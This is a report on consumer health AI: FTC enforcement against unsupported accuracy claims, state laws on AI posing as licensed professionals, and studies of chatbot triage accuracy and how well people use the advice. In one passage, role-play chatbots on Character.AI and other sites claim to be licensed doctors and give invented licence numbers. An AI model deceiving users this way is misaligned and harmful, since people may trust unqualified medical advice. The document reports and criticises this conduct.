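HeHealth, a San Francisco company, launched Calmara in March 2024 for people who wanted to know on the spot whether a sexual partner had an infection. The user uploaded a photograph of the partner's penis, and the software checked it for signs of disease. In a July letter to the founders, the FTC (2024) quoted their claims, including accuracy of up to 94.4% for more than ten conditions, among them syphilis, herpes and HPV. The company had also promised "clear, science-backed answers about your partner's sexual health status".

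HeHealth relied mainly on one study. The researchers trained and tested the software using some images from people who had never taken a diagnostic test, so nobody could be sure which of those images showed an infection. If someone had labelled a harmless irritation as herpes, the software would learn to call similar irritations herpes, and the researchers would score that answer as correct. An accuracy figure from such data partly measures agreement with labels that may be wrong.

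The test set was also small, an acknowledged limit on the precision of the findings. In an invented example, software that gets 17 of 18 photographs right scores 94.4%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 73% to nearly 100%. If it got 170 of 180 right, the score would be the same, but the plausible range would narrow to about 90% to 97%. The words "up to" weaken the claim further, because they refer only to the best result.

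Four of the five authors worked for HeHealth or were its paid consultants. Companies often run the first studies of their own products, and that does not make the results wrong. But researchers choose which images to include and how to score them, and FTC staff give more weight to a finding that an independent team has repeated.

HeHealth's advertising covered ten or more conditions, but the study included only four sexually transmitted infections and provided no evidence for the others.

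FTC staff also pointed out that the software had learned to recognise visible marks and lesions, so it was far less likely to be right about a person whose infection caused no symptoms. A better study would not have solved this. Suppose that 100 people photograph infected partners, 40 of whom have a visible lesion. Software that recognises 94% of the visible infections would catch about 38 and miss the other 62. An obvious sore already gives a user reason to worry, so the people most likely to rely on a clear result are those who can see nothing wrong, and their photographs gave the app the least evidence of infection.

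HeHealth's own paper disclosed the untested images, the small test set and the authors' ties to the company, but the advertisement gave the 94.4% figure without these details.

On 10 June 2024, the FTC sent HeHealth a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information, seeking the evidence behind its accuracy claims and details of its privacy practices. The next day it notified the company that making health claims without proper evidence is unlawful, and that doing so in future could bring civil penalties of up to $51,744 per violation. Within a month, HeHealth had agreed to shut down Calmara and a similar app, remove the advertising, delete its customers' personal information, and refund American customers who had unfulfilled purchases and responded to its refund notice. The founders promised that neither they nor any company they controlled would misrepresent what a similar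 product could detect.

Staff then closed the investigation, citing these steps and the small number of American users and sales. They had called the evidence "problematic" but did not determine whether HeHealth had violated the law. The investigation therefore set no formal standard for companies with similar apps.

### The melanoma apps

In February 2015, the FTC brought cases over two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole and entered some details, and the app rated the risk of melanoma as low, medium or high. The FTC charged that the sellers lacked adequate evidence for their claims that the apps could assess this risk accurately, even at an early stage. According to the FTC, Health Discovery Corporation, which had sold MelApp for $1.99 since 2011, also claimed that the app's accuracy was scientifically proven.

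Health Discovery Corporation had to pay $17,963. Kristi Kimball and her company, which launched Mole Detective in January 2012, had to pay $3,930. Together, these payments came to $21,893, probably much less than a good clinical study would have cost the sellers. Avrom Lasarow, whose British company took over Mole Detective that August, did not settle at first. He later agreed to a settlement with a judgment of $58,623, which the FTC reported was suspended because he was unable to pay.

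The conditions on future claims were stricter. Health Discovery Corporation and Kimball may not claim that a device detects melanoma unless they have evidence from testing it in people. Millar, who writes about consumer protection law, reports that qualified researchers must conduct the testing, which must be blinded and include a range of lesions. The range matters because an app that can tell an obvious melanoma from a freckle may still fail on the doubtful moles that people worry about.

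The commissioners approved both cases four to one. Ohlhausen (2015) explained her dissent in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*. She agreed that the sellers had no evidence for one claim, that their apps were better than checking one's own moles with the ABCDE list of warning signs (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution), and she would have supported a case limited to that claim. But the FTC had accused the sellers of promising accuracy in general, and she asked, "Accurate compared to what?" The advertisements urged people to keep seeing a dermatologist and never offered the apps as a substitute. She feared that developers would have to match dermatologists' accuracy even if they had claimed much less, and that this burden on "a relatively safe product" would discourage apps that could help people with little access to care.

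The majority thought reasonable consumers could take the same advertisements to promise an assessment as accurate as a dermatologist's. They added, in a passage Ohlhausen quotes, that a seller whose tests showed 60% accuracy could advertise that figure as long as the advertisement did not suggest higher accuracy.

Ohlhausen was right that the FTC could have surveyed consumers instead of relying on its own reading of the advertisements. Her fear that apps would have to match dermatologists is less convincing, because the orders specified the kind of test and not the score. She also gave little weight to false reassurance. A phone app can't injure anyone directly, but a "low risk" rating could persuade someone with melanoma to put off seeing a doctor, a harm the Pfizer factor on false claims is meant to cover. The majority's example is also flawed because it relies on an accuracy figure alone.

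### A blood pressure reading without a cuff

Aura Labs sold its Instant Blood Pressure app for $3.99 to $4.99. Users entered their sex, age, height and weight, put a finger over the phone's rear camera and held the phone against their chest. According to the FTC, the company claimed that the app could replace an arm cuff and was just as accurate. The founder also gave the app a five-star review without mentioning his connection to the company.

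The app's readings were significantly less accurate than a cuff's. The FTC's complaint, quoted in Keller and Heckman's *FTC Takes Aim Blood Pressure and Breathalyzer App Ads*, cited studies showing "clinically and statistically significant deviations" between the two. Most buyers could not have noticed the difference. Blood pressure tends to rise with age and weight, so software could produce a believable number from the user's profile alone, but that number would not help someone whose pressure is unusually high.

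The blood pressure app made more than $600,000 in sales between June 2014 and June 2015. A federal judge signed the settlement order on 9 December 2016, about two and a half years after the first sales, according to Inside Privacy's *Blood Pressure App Settles FTC Deception Charges*. The order bars similar accuracy claims without proper evidence and imposes ten years of reporting and compliance duties. It also includes a $595,945 judgment, suspended because the defendants could not pay.

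The company, by then known as AuraLife, called the settlement a win. It stressed that it had admitted no fault and paid nothing, and that the FTC did not dispute the published performance of its current product (AuraLife, 2016). That defence does not address the original advertisements, because a product can perform as its published figures describe and still be less accurate than a blood pressure cuff.

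### Federal and state action in 2025 and 2026

The FTC still pursues false claims about AI and poorly supported claims about health, but has mostly handled the two separately in recent cases. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) covers a January settlement with Growth Cave over AI marketing unrelated to health. Later in the year, the startup Air AI settled charges that it had misled small businesses about their likely earnings. CFO Dive reported an $18 million judgment, of which the operators will pay $50,000.

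In April 2026, the FTC obtained a $4 million judgment against the sellers of TruHeight, supplements advertised as increasing height. The company's "clinical evidence" came from a single study of 32 people, which it had sponsored, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale*. The FTC objected to the study's size, length and randomisation, much as its staff had questioned HeHealth's. In July the agency sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, but over privacy and subscriptions, according to CBS News' *FTC sues Hims & Hers* (2026).

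A court decision may make it harder for the FTC to bring false advertising cases. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard Monthly Update April 2026* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out an FTC order against the tax software company Intuit. The court held that the FTC must take such cases to federal court instead of its own administrative judges. The ruling applies only in that circuit, but companies elsewhere are likely to raise the same argument. The law firm adds that the administrative process is currently the FTC's only way to obtain money when it does not allege a breach of a specific rule or statute.

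States have concentrated on chatbots falsely presented as professionals. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bans implying that an AI system has a professional licence, whether in a company's advertising or in the system's output. The ban would cover a chatbot that signs its messages "MD". Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the licensing board for the profession can seek an injunction. The law has no provision on accuracy, so a chatbot that gives bad advice without claiming a licence does not violate it.

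Pennsylvania sued the role-playing site Character.AI on 1 May 2026 under its existing law on medical practice. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator told Emilie, a character listed as a "doctor of psychiatry", that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot raised the possibility of depression, offered an assessment, and gave him an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times. The state does not have to show that the chatbot harmed anyone to get an injunction.

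That June, a reporter repeated the experiment on other popular companion and role-playing sites (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*). Chatbots on five of the sites gave false licence numbers, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. Impersonation laws therefore seem to have little bearing on the general assistants that many people ask about their health.

Some states have gone further for mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

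Private lawsuits deal more directly with the quality of the advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A Florida man alleges that the chatbot's advice nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The plaintiffs in both suits accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. These are allegations, and a suit of this kind can begin only after someone believes they have been hurt.

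### What enforcement after sale can reach

Enforcement after sale works best against a specific claim that a company cannot support. The Calmara app was off the market about four months after its launch and five weeks after the FTC asked for the evidence. The FTC did not need to decide whether the app was a medical device. Enforcing after sale also spares the makers of harmless products the cost and delay of a review before sale. But the earlier apps stayed on sale much longer before the FTC acted.

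| Product | On sale from | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelApp | 2011 | Settlement announced February 2015 | $17,963 payment |
| Mole Detective (Kimball) | January 2012 | Settlement announced February 2015 | $3,930 payment |
| Mole Detective (Lasarow) | August 2012 | Lawsuit in February 2015, later settlement | $58,623 judgment, suspended |
| Instant Blood Pressure | June 2014 | Court order in December 2016 | $595,945 judgment, suspended |
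| Calmara | March 2024 | Withdrawal agreed in July 2024 | Refunds for some unfulfilled purchases |

These sums are a weak deterrent. Even if Aura Labs had paid in full, it would have lost roughly what it took in sales. A seller that risks only its revenue, and has a fair chance of never attracting the FTC's attention, may still expect to make a profit. The notice HeHealth received is a stronger deterrent because a hundred later violations could have cost it more than $5 million, but a penalty that large deters only a company that has the money to pay it.

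Larger companies have more to lose, but they can also afford lawyers who keep their claims modest. The FTC can still argue that a cautious advertisement implies a stronger claim, though the melanoma cases show how easily people can disagree about what an advertisement implies. Chatbots are even harder to police this way, because the substantiation rule covers what OpenAI claims about ChatGPT but doesn't require evidence for each answer ChatGPT gives. If OpenAI stopped advertising its models' medical abilities, millions of people would probably keep asking ChatGPT about their symptoms.

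Withdrawing a product also does little for people who have already acted on its results. HeHealth promised to delete its customers' data, which protected their privacy but left the company with no obvious way to warn anyone Calmara had wrongly reassured.

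## How accurate are consumer health AI products when outsiders test them?

Results have varied widely when outsiders test consumer health AI. Skin photo apps have missed many of the cancers researchers showed them. Chatbots usually recognise a textbook emergency but do worse when the danger is less obvious, and their scores can change greatly depending on how researchers phrase the question and grade the answer. Many products have no published tests.

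### Skin photo apps

Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, searched for every study up to April 2019 that checked an app's assessment against a laboratory diagnosis, follow-up or an expert's opinion. They found nine, covering six named apps. SkinVision's app flagged 80% of malignant or premalignant lesions (95% confidence interval 63% to 92%) and cleared 78% of the others. Its true miss rate could therefore have been anywhere from 8% to 37%.

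Even these figures probably overstate the apps' accuracy, because clinicians took the photographs and, in most of the studies, also chose the lesions. Some researchers left out moles that were difficult to diagnose. The software also could not assess many of the photographs, up to 45% in one study. MelApp, which the FTC later acted against, could not read 14 of 35 lesions in a British study, and only two of the remaining 21 were melanomas, too few to estimate sensitivity. Freeman and colleagues concluded that people could not rely on such apps to detect every melanoma, and expected the apps to perform worse for ordinary users.

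A later and much larger study, *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, compared SkinVision's app with dermatologists on 1,204 pigmented lesions. The dermatologists caught 83% of the melanomas and correctly cleared 93% of the harmless lesions. The app caught between 41% and 83% of the melanomas and correctly cleared between 60% and 83% of the harmless lesions, according to the review *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases*. At best, it found as many melanomas as the dermatologists did, with many more false alarms. It rated 27 times as many lesions "high risk".

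*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested cheaper and less studied products. The researchers uploaded photographs of 102 skin lesions with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, half of them cancerous, to three paid apps and to ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o). On average, the four products recognised 47% of the cancers as malignant and 72% of the harmless lesions as benign. ChatGPT, the only free product, caught 30 of the 51 cancers. The paid apps, which cost $5 to $10 a week, caught between 17 and 26. Skin Scanner, an Acina app, caught the most of the three but also classed 20 of the 51 harmless lesions as cancers. The researchers also tried AI Dermatologist, apparently the Acina product described earlier, but stopped because it returned errors for most of the photographs.

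The test was small, and GPT-4o is too old to be a good guide to how ChatGPT performs today. Half of the lesions were cancers. If only 2% had been, about 3% of the alerts would have been correct.

Most skin apps have had less scrutiny than this. *Current State of Dermatology Mobile Applications With Artificial Intelligence Features* (Wongvibulsin, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found 41 English-language dermatology apps that used AI. The FDA had approved none of them, and only two disclosed this to users. *Mobile Applications in Dermatology From 2013 to 2025* (Kamel, Ziogaite and colleagues, 2025) counted 176, but it included apps that score beauty or recommend skincare products, and the team read the store descriptions without testing the apps.

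Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026) reports on a European audit in which dermatologists had identified 38 apps for detecting skin cancer by May 2026. Their latest search added 17 of these, and they could link only one of the 17 to peer-reviewed evidence. Clear information about cost was available for 92% of the 38 apps, but information about the extent of validation was available for only 32%. Missing evidence doesn't prove that an app is inaccurate, but it leaves buyers unable to tell which apps are accurate.

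### A wearable with published figures

Apple has published sensitivity and specificity figures for the Apple Watch's hypertension feature, but they come from its own validation study. The software flagged about 41% of participants who had hypertension and about 8% of those who did not. Apple accepted many missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms, which is defensible for software used by millions of people. But it means that a wearer who gets no notification has learned very little about whether they have hypertension.

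Independent researchers would find this study expensive to repeat, because they would have to recruit people with and without hypertension, have them wear the watch for 30 days and collect cuff readings over the same period. A chatbot is much easier to test, because a researcher can type in an invented case and read the answer a minute later.

### The ChatGPT Health test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that began two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They varied each of the 60 versions in 16 ways by changing the patient's race and sex, adding or removing a comment from friends or family about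 the symptoms, and adding or removing an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, which produced 960 responses.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor within weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians decided beforehand which answers were acceptable. In the vignettes with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health was right 93% of the time at level B and 77% at level C, the middle levels of urgency. It did much worse on the least and most urgent cases. It advised a doctor's visit in 65% of cases that people could have managed at home, and in 52% of emergencies it advised less urgent care than the patient needed.

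The 52% figure, which attracted the most attention, represents 33 errors in 64 responses to only four vignettes. The vignettes describe two patients, one with a severe asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. The 64 responses come from repeating these cases with small changes, so they are not a sample of 64 different emergencies. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved the asthma patient.

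The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these responses to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because the researchers didn't choose the cases to represent the emergencies that users describe.

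The 99% figure that OpenAI gave six months later for its newer models' emergency advice has the same problem, because the result depends on which emergencies the tester includes. In January, ChatGPT Health would have had a perfect score on a test containing only strokes and a score of one in eight on a test containing only this asthma attack.

The asthma errors still matter. The patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, ChatGPT Health described his slightly high carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but usually advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A person with no medical training would have little reason to question that advice, since the same response had identified the danger.

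The test also found a problem with the banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on his risk. Race and sex had no significant effect on the triage advice, but the samples were too small to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

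Reports of the headline figure did not always include these qualifications. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, mentioned the good performance on textbook cases but not that the emergency rate came from four vignettes. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* told family doctors that ChatGPT Health had under-triaged "52% of true emergencies" and also did not mention the four vignettes.

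### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the prompt had caused some of the errors. The prompt required the model to give a letter, a short explanation and a confidence score, to use only the information in the message, and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first. People who consult a chatbot at home don't impose these rules.

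The team could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. They used six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead, and reached them through an API, a connection that lets a program send questions directly to a model. From the released data, they took the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations. They then presented each case in four formats, keeping the medical facts the same:

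1. The original prompt, with all its rules and a letter as the answer.
2. The original description without the rules, so that the model answered in its own words.
3. A message rewritten to sound like a patient, again with an answer in the model's own words.
4. The same patient-style message, with an instruction to reply with one letter only.

A doctor who had not seen any of the answers checked the rewritten messages. The team replaced eight that had altered the facts or made the case sound more or less urgent. Each model answered every case twice, except in format 2, where it answered once.

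Across all 60 vignettes, the format made only a modest difference. The models gave an acceptable answer 82% of the time with the original prompt and 81% without its rules. With a patient-style message, they did so 79% of the time when they could answer freely and 84% when they had to choose a letter. ChatGPT Health had scored 80% on these basic versions of the vignettes, so its overall accuracy was similar to that of the other models.

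Format made a far bigger difference in the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many responses recommended something less urgent than "go to the emergency department now". Where the two graders disagreed, it shows both counts.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original study | Six models, original prompt | Original wording, free answer | Patient-style message, free answer | Patient-style message, forced letter |
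|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 1 or 0 of 6 | 5 or 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 5 or 1 of 6 | 9 or 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

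The 17% and the 52% are not directly comparable, because the original study included all 16 variations of each vignette. On the four basic versions alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one case in four. But the second row of the table is hard to explain by format, because the prompts were essentially the same. ChatGPT Health gave the asthma patient with test results insufficiently urgent advice in 13 of 16 responses, while the other six models never did. ChatGPT Health was running a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, at the time, and the weakness may have come from that model or from how OpenAI had set up the product.

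### Why free answers are hard to grade

The scale has no level between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the models' free-form answers often recommended something in between. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, a typical answer was that this looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his blood sugar and ketones immediately and be seen that day. If the readings were high or he couldn't take them, he should go to the emergency department.

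Fraile Navarro and colleagues had two AI models convert each free-text answer into a letter for urgency, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. These graders usually scored "Get seen today" as a C, which counted as a missed emergency. Every free-text miss in the patient-style format was a C, never anything less urgent. When the tested models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D for this patient all 12 times.

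The table's third row has the clearest evidence of a grading problem. Two graders read the same six free answers to the original wording, and one counted five missed emergencies while the other counted one.

Some of the advice may also have become less urgent, because the models wrote a new response for each format and could add conditions when they had room. A patient told to be seen today might wait for an afternoon appointment, while one told to go to the emergency department now would probably go right away. The team acknowledges that its design cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in the grade.

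Requiring a model to answer with a letter doesn't always make it look better. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on their own asthma case. It never chose emergency care in 25 runs that required a letter, but recommended it in all 25 runs where it answered in its own words. The researchers had initially argued that natural conversation improves a chatbot's performance, but dropped that claim after the original vignettes gave the opposite result.

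The doctors also disagree about the right answer. The three physicians in Ramaswamy's study based their ratings on clinical guidelines, agreed closely with one another, and wrote that no experienced clinician would delay care in these cases. The physician who audited the replication did not think an emergency visit was the only defensible advice for an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences. This physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but that is one doctor's view of a small sample. If the asthma label is too strict, most of the errors behind the 52% figure are disagreements between clinicians.

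Neither study shows how ChatGPT Health would handle these emergencies in an ordinary conversation. In the replication, about 60% of the patient-style free answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the researchers never replied. A better test would supply answers written in advance, so that the model could ask about the blood sugar reading and then give its final advice. The replication team considers this the most important experiment still missing.

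### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of emergencies. Its 112 vignettes describe problems such as psychosis, eating disorders, drug withdrawal and confusion, each at four levels of urgency. The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the chatbots all answered the same small set of cases. In every miss, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The chatbots had often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly, but treated the lack of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait.

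Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 (97%) overstated the urgency. When a person needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots recommended something faster 80% of the time. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases the most. A company could therefore reduce the number of emergencies its chatbot misses by making it recommend urgent care more often, without making it any better at distinguishing urgent cases from less urgent ones. Clinicians also found cases of intermediate urgency difficult, and any two of them agreed on the level of urgency for a vignette only 63% of the time on average.

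Changing the format made little difference in this study. When the researchers removed the definitions of the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots recognised 96% of the emergencies, up from 94%. The two studies may differ because one sentence leaves little room for the conditional plans that complicated the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

The patients' messages also favoured the chatbots. An AI model wrote them, with a median length of 564 words, and included every fact needed to judge the case. Few people in a crisis write messages that long and complete. Three of the paper's authors work for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot Health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

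Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a result for OpenEvidence, another medical AI service, on the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, all in the versions without test results. Along with the replication's asthma results, this suggests that products perform differently on the same cases, even if no single percentage describes any of them well.

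### Consumer chatbots in July 2026

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of the problems in the earlier tests. The researchers asked 150 questions about breathing and lung problems on the public websites of ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, and let the chatbots answer freely. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Their scale included same-day care as a separate level, and they based the grade on advice that applied to the symptoms in the question.

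| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88% | 81% | 74% |
| Answers with a major safety error | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Under-triage in the 50 emergencies | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Same clinical advice when asked again | 94% | 89% | 85% |

The best of the three chatbots gave advice that was not urgent enough in four of the 50 emergencies. If its true miss rate were 1%, as OpenAI's figure for its latest models would imply, four or more misses in 50 would happen in only about one test in 600. OpenAI's figure therefore does not apply to every reasonable set of cases, though it could still be correct, since the company may have tested a different model on easier emergencies.

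When Xiao and colleagues repeated the questions about ten days later, Grok's advice changed in a clinically important way for roughly one question in seven (last row of the table), which matters to anyone who asks only once. The changes could be due partly to the randomness built into these models and partly to an update in between. The researchers could not tell, because the websites showed them only the model's name. Their test also stopped after one answer, so, like the earlier tests, it could not show what happens when a chatbot needs to ask a question.

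### What hinders outside testing

Companies can change a chatbot without telling outsiders. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) points out that a clinical trial specifies the exact drug dose or device version, while researchers testing a chatbot often cannot specify the version they tested. An update may fix a dangerous error or introduce a new one just after researchers report their results. Models can also become unavailable. When Weilnhammer's team tried to repeat some failed queries in August 2026, it could no longer reach Grok-3 or Grok-4 through the service it had used in March.

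Personalisation makes results harder to reproduce. A chatbot may use a user's past conversations, location or subscription, and the companies don't disclose which of these affect its health advice. Gorijavolu and colleagues created simulated users with different locations, beliefs and social circumstances to test whether a chatbot would tell each of them what they wanted to hear. They could not always reset the chatbot to a neutral state, so when two simulated users received different answers, the team could not tell whether the chatbot had adapted to them or its answers had varied by chance. Simple factual questions were less of a problem because the answers stayed fairly stable, but they are also less likely to reveal whether a chatbot will agree with a patient who keeps insisting that his chest pain is nothing.

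Most large studies avoid these difficulties by using an API. But a consumer product combines a model with hidden instructions, safety filters, memory and sometimes the user's medical records, and an API query may involve none of these. For example, the crisis banner in ChatGPT Health appeared inconsistently, but a test of the underlying model alone could not have revealed this because the banner is part of the product. API results can therefore make a product look worse or better than it is.

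Testing the public website is more realistic but hard to do at scale. Companies limit how many questions an account can send, use software to detect automated queries, and restrict such testing in their terms of service. A researcher who breaks the terms could lose the account or face legal action. Researchers can ask 150 questions by hand, but they can't run thousands of long conversations with different kinds of users that way. OpenAI doesn't face these limits when it tests its own models, and it designed HealthBench, a benchmark it uses to evaluate their answers to health questions.

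## Do people make better health decisions with AI advice?

Accurate AI advice does not reliably lead to better decisions. In a British experiment, people who used chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than people who used a search engine or any other source they chose. Some other products have done better. At a Chinese hospital, offering patients a chatbot changed the treatment they received, but the researchers could not tell whether the change helped them.

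An accurate chatbot can fail its users in several ways. They may leave out an important symptom without knowing it matters. They may pick a wrong explanation when the chatbot lists the right one among several. Or they may understand the advice and ignore it. These losses multiply. Suppose that 80% of users describe their symptoms fully, the chatbot answers 95% of those people correctly, and 70% of the people with a correct answer act on it. Only 53% of users would then receive correct advice and follow it, although the chatbot would score 95% on a test that supplied every fact.

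### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill in everyday life and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

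The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants had to say what care they needed and name the conditions behind their choice. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so people using a chatbot had to decide what to tell it. Each group gave 600 responses.

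| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and about 43% of all those answers were right. With 600 responses per group, the study could have missed a difference of about five percentage points, but probably not a large improvement. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

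Choosing the right care usually matters more to a patient's health than naming the illness. The models' own errors were a large part of why people chose the wrong care. On average, someone who copied in the whole scenario and followed the advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly more than four times in ten.

The models were much better at naming conditions, so the conversations explain more of that gap. When participants described the case, the models named a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information, though in seven of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest. The models also made mistakes. When two users sent similar messages about a subarachnoid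 haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Many participants left the right condition out of their final answer even when a model had named it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

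Users don't deserve all the blame for this. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask questions instead of waiting for a complete account. A chatbot for the public needs to be able to do the same.

Companies could test for these problems more cheaply with simulated patients, but the results may not predict how people will perform. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it did better than the human participants, choosing the right course of action 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. The simulated patients and the people also named the right conditions in different scenarios. Scores on medical exam questions were poor predictors too. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on questions about a topic while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly.

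The experiment was still artificial, because participants were not ill and received £2.25 for taking part. A person in real pain might try harder and could check for a symptom that the chatbot asked about, but might also be too frightened to read carefully. The control group could use a good free health website, and people without a source they trust might gain more from a chatbot.

### Would newer models do better?

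The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now out of date. The July 2026 test of consumer chatbots described earlier suggests that the models' own advice has improved, but that test did not include human users, who can forget to mention a symptom or misread a reply.

A co-author of the Oxford study wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The article does not describe those studies, so it is weak evidence. The Oxford paper is more cautious and calls it unclear whether better models will improve results with real users.

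The benchmark *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tests whether models can draw out information over several rounds of conversation. In one comparison, two simulated patients both had heart failure. One mentioned the most useful details early, and the model asked good follow-up questions and diagnosed it correctly. The other described the problem vaguely, and the model asked generic questions and got the diagnosis wrong. The model that asked the fewest questions stopped after five turns and was right only 25% of the time. These results fit the Oxford transcripts, but they come from simulated patients, which were a poor substitute for people in the Oxford study.

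### Asking better questions

A product that prompts users for relevant facts may be more useful than one that relies on users to volunteer them. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial in which laypeople used either a symptom checker or a large language model. The share of correct decisions about care rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with the symptom checker, which the team described as high-performing. People who used the language model started at 54.8% and did not improve.

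Symptom checkers usually ask a structured series of questions, so users don't have to work out what is relevant. That could explain the difference, but so could the quality of the particular checker. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom checkers gave the right advice between 11.5% and 90% of the time. Laypeople without help were right 47.3% to 62.4% of the time, so following a bad checker could easily make their decisions worse. Language models were right 57.8% to 76% of the time, so even following their advice perfectly would improve decisions only to a limited extent.

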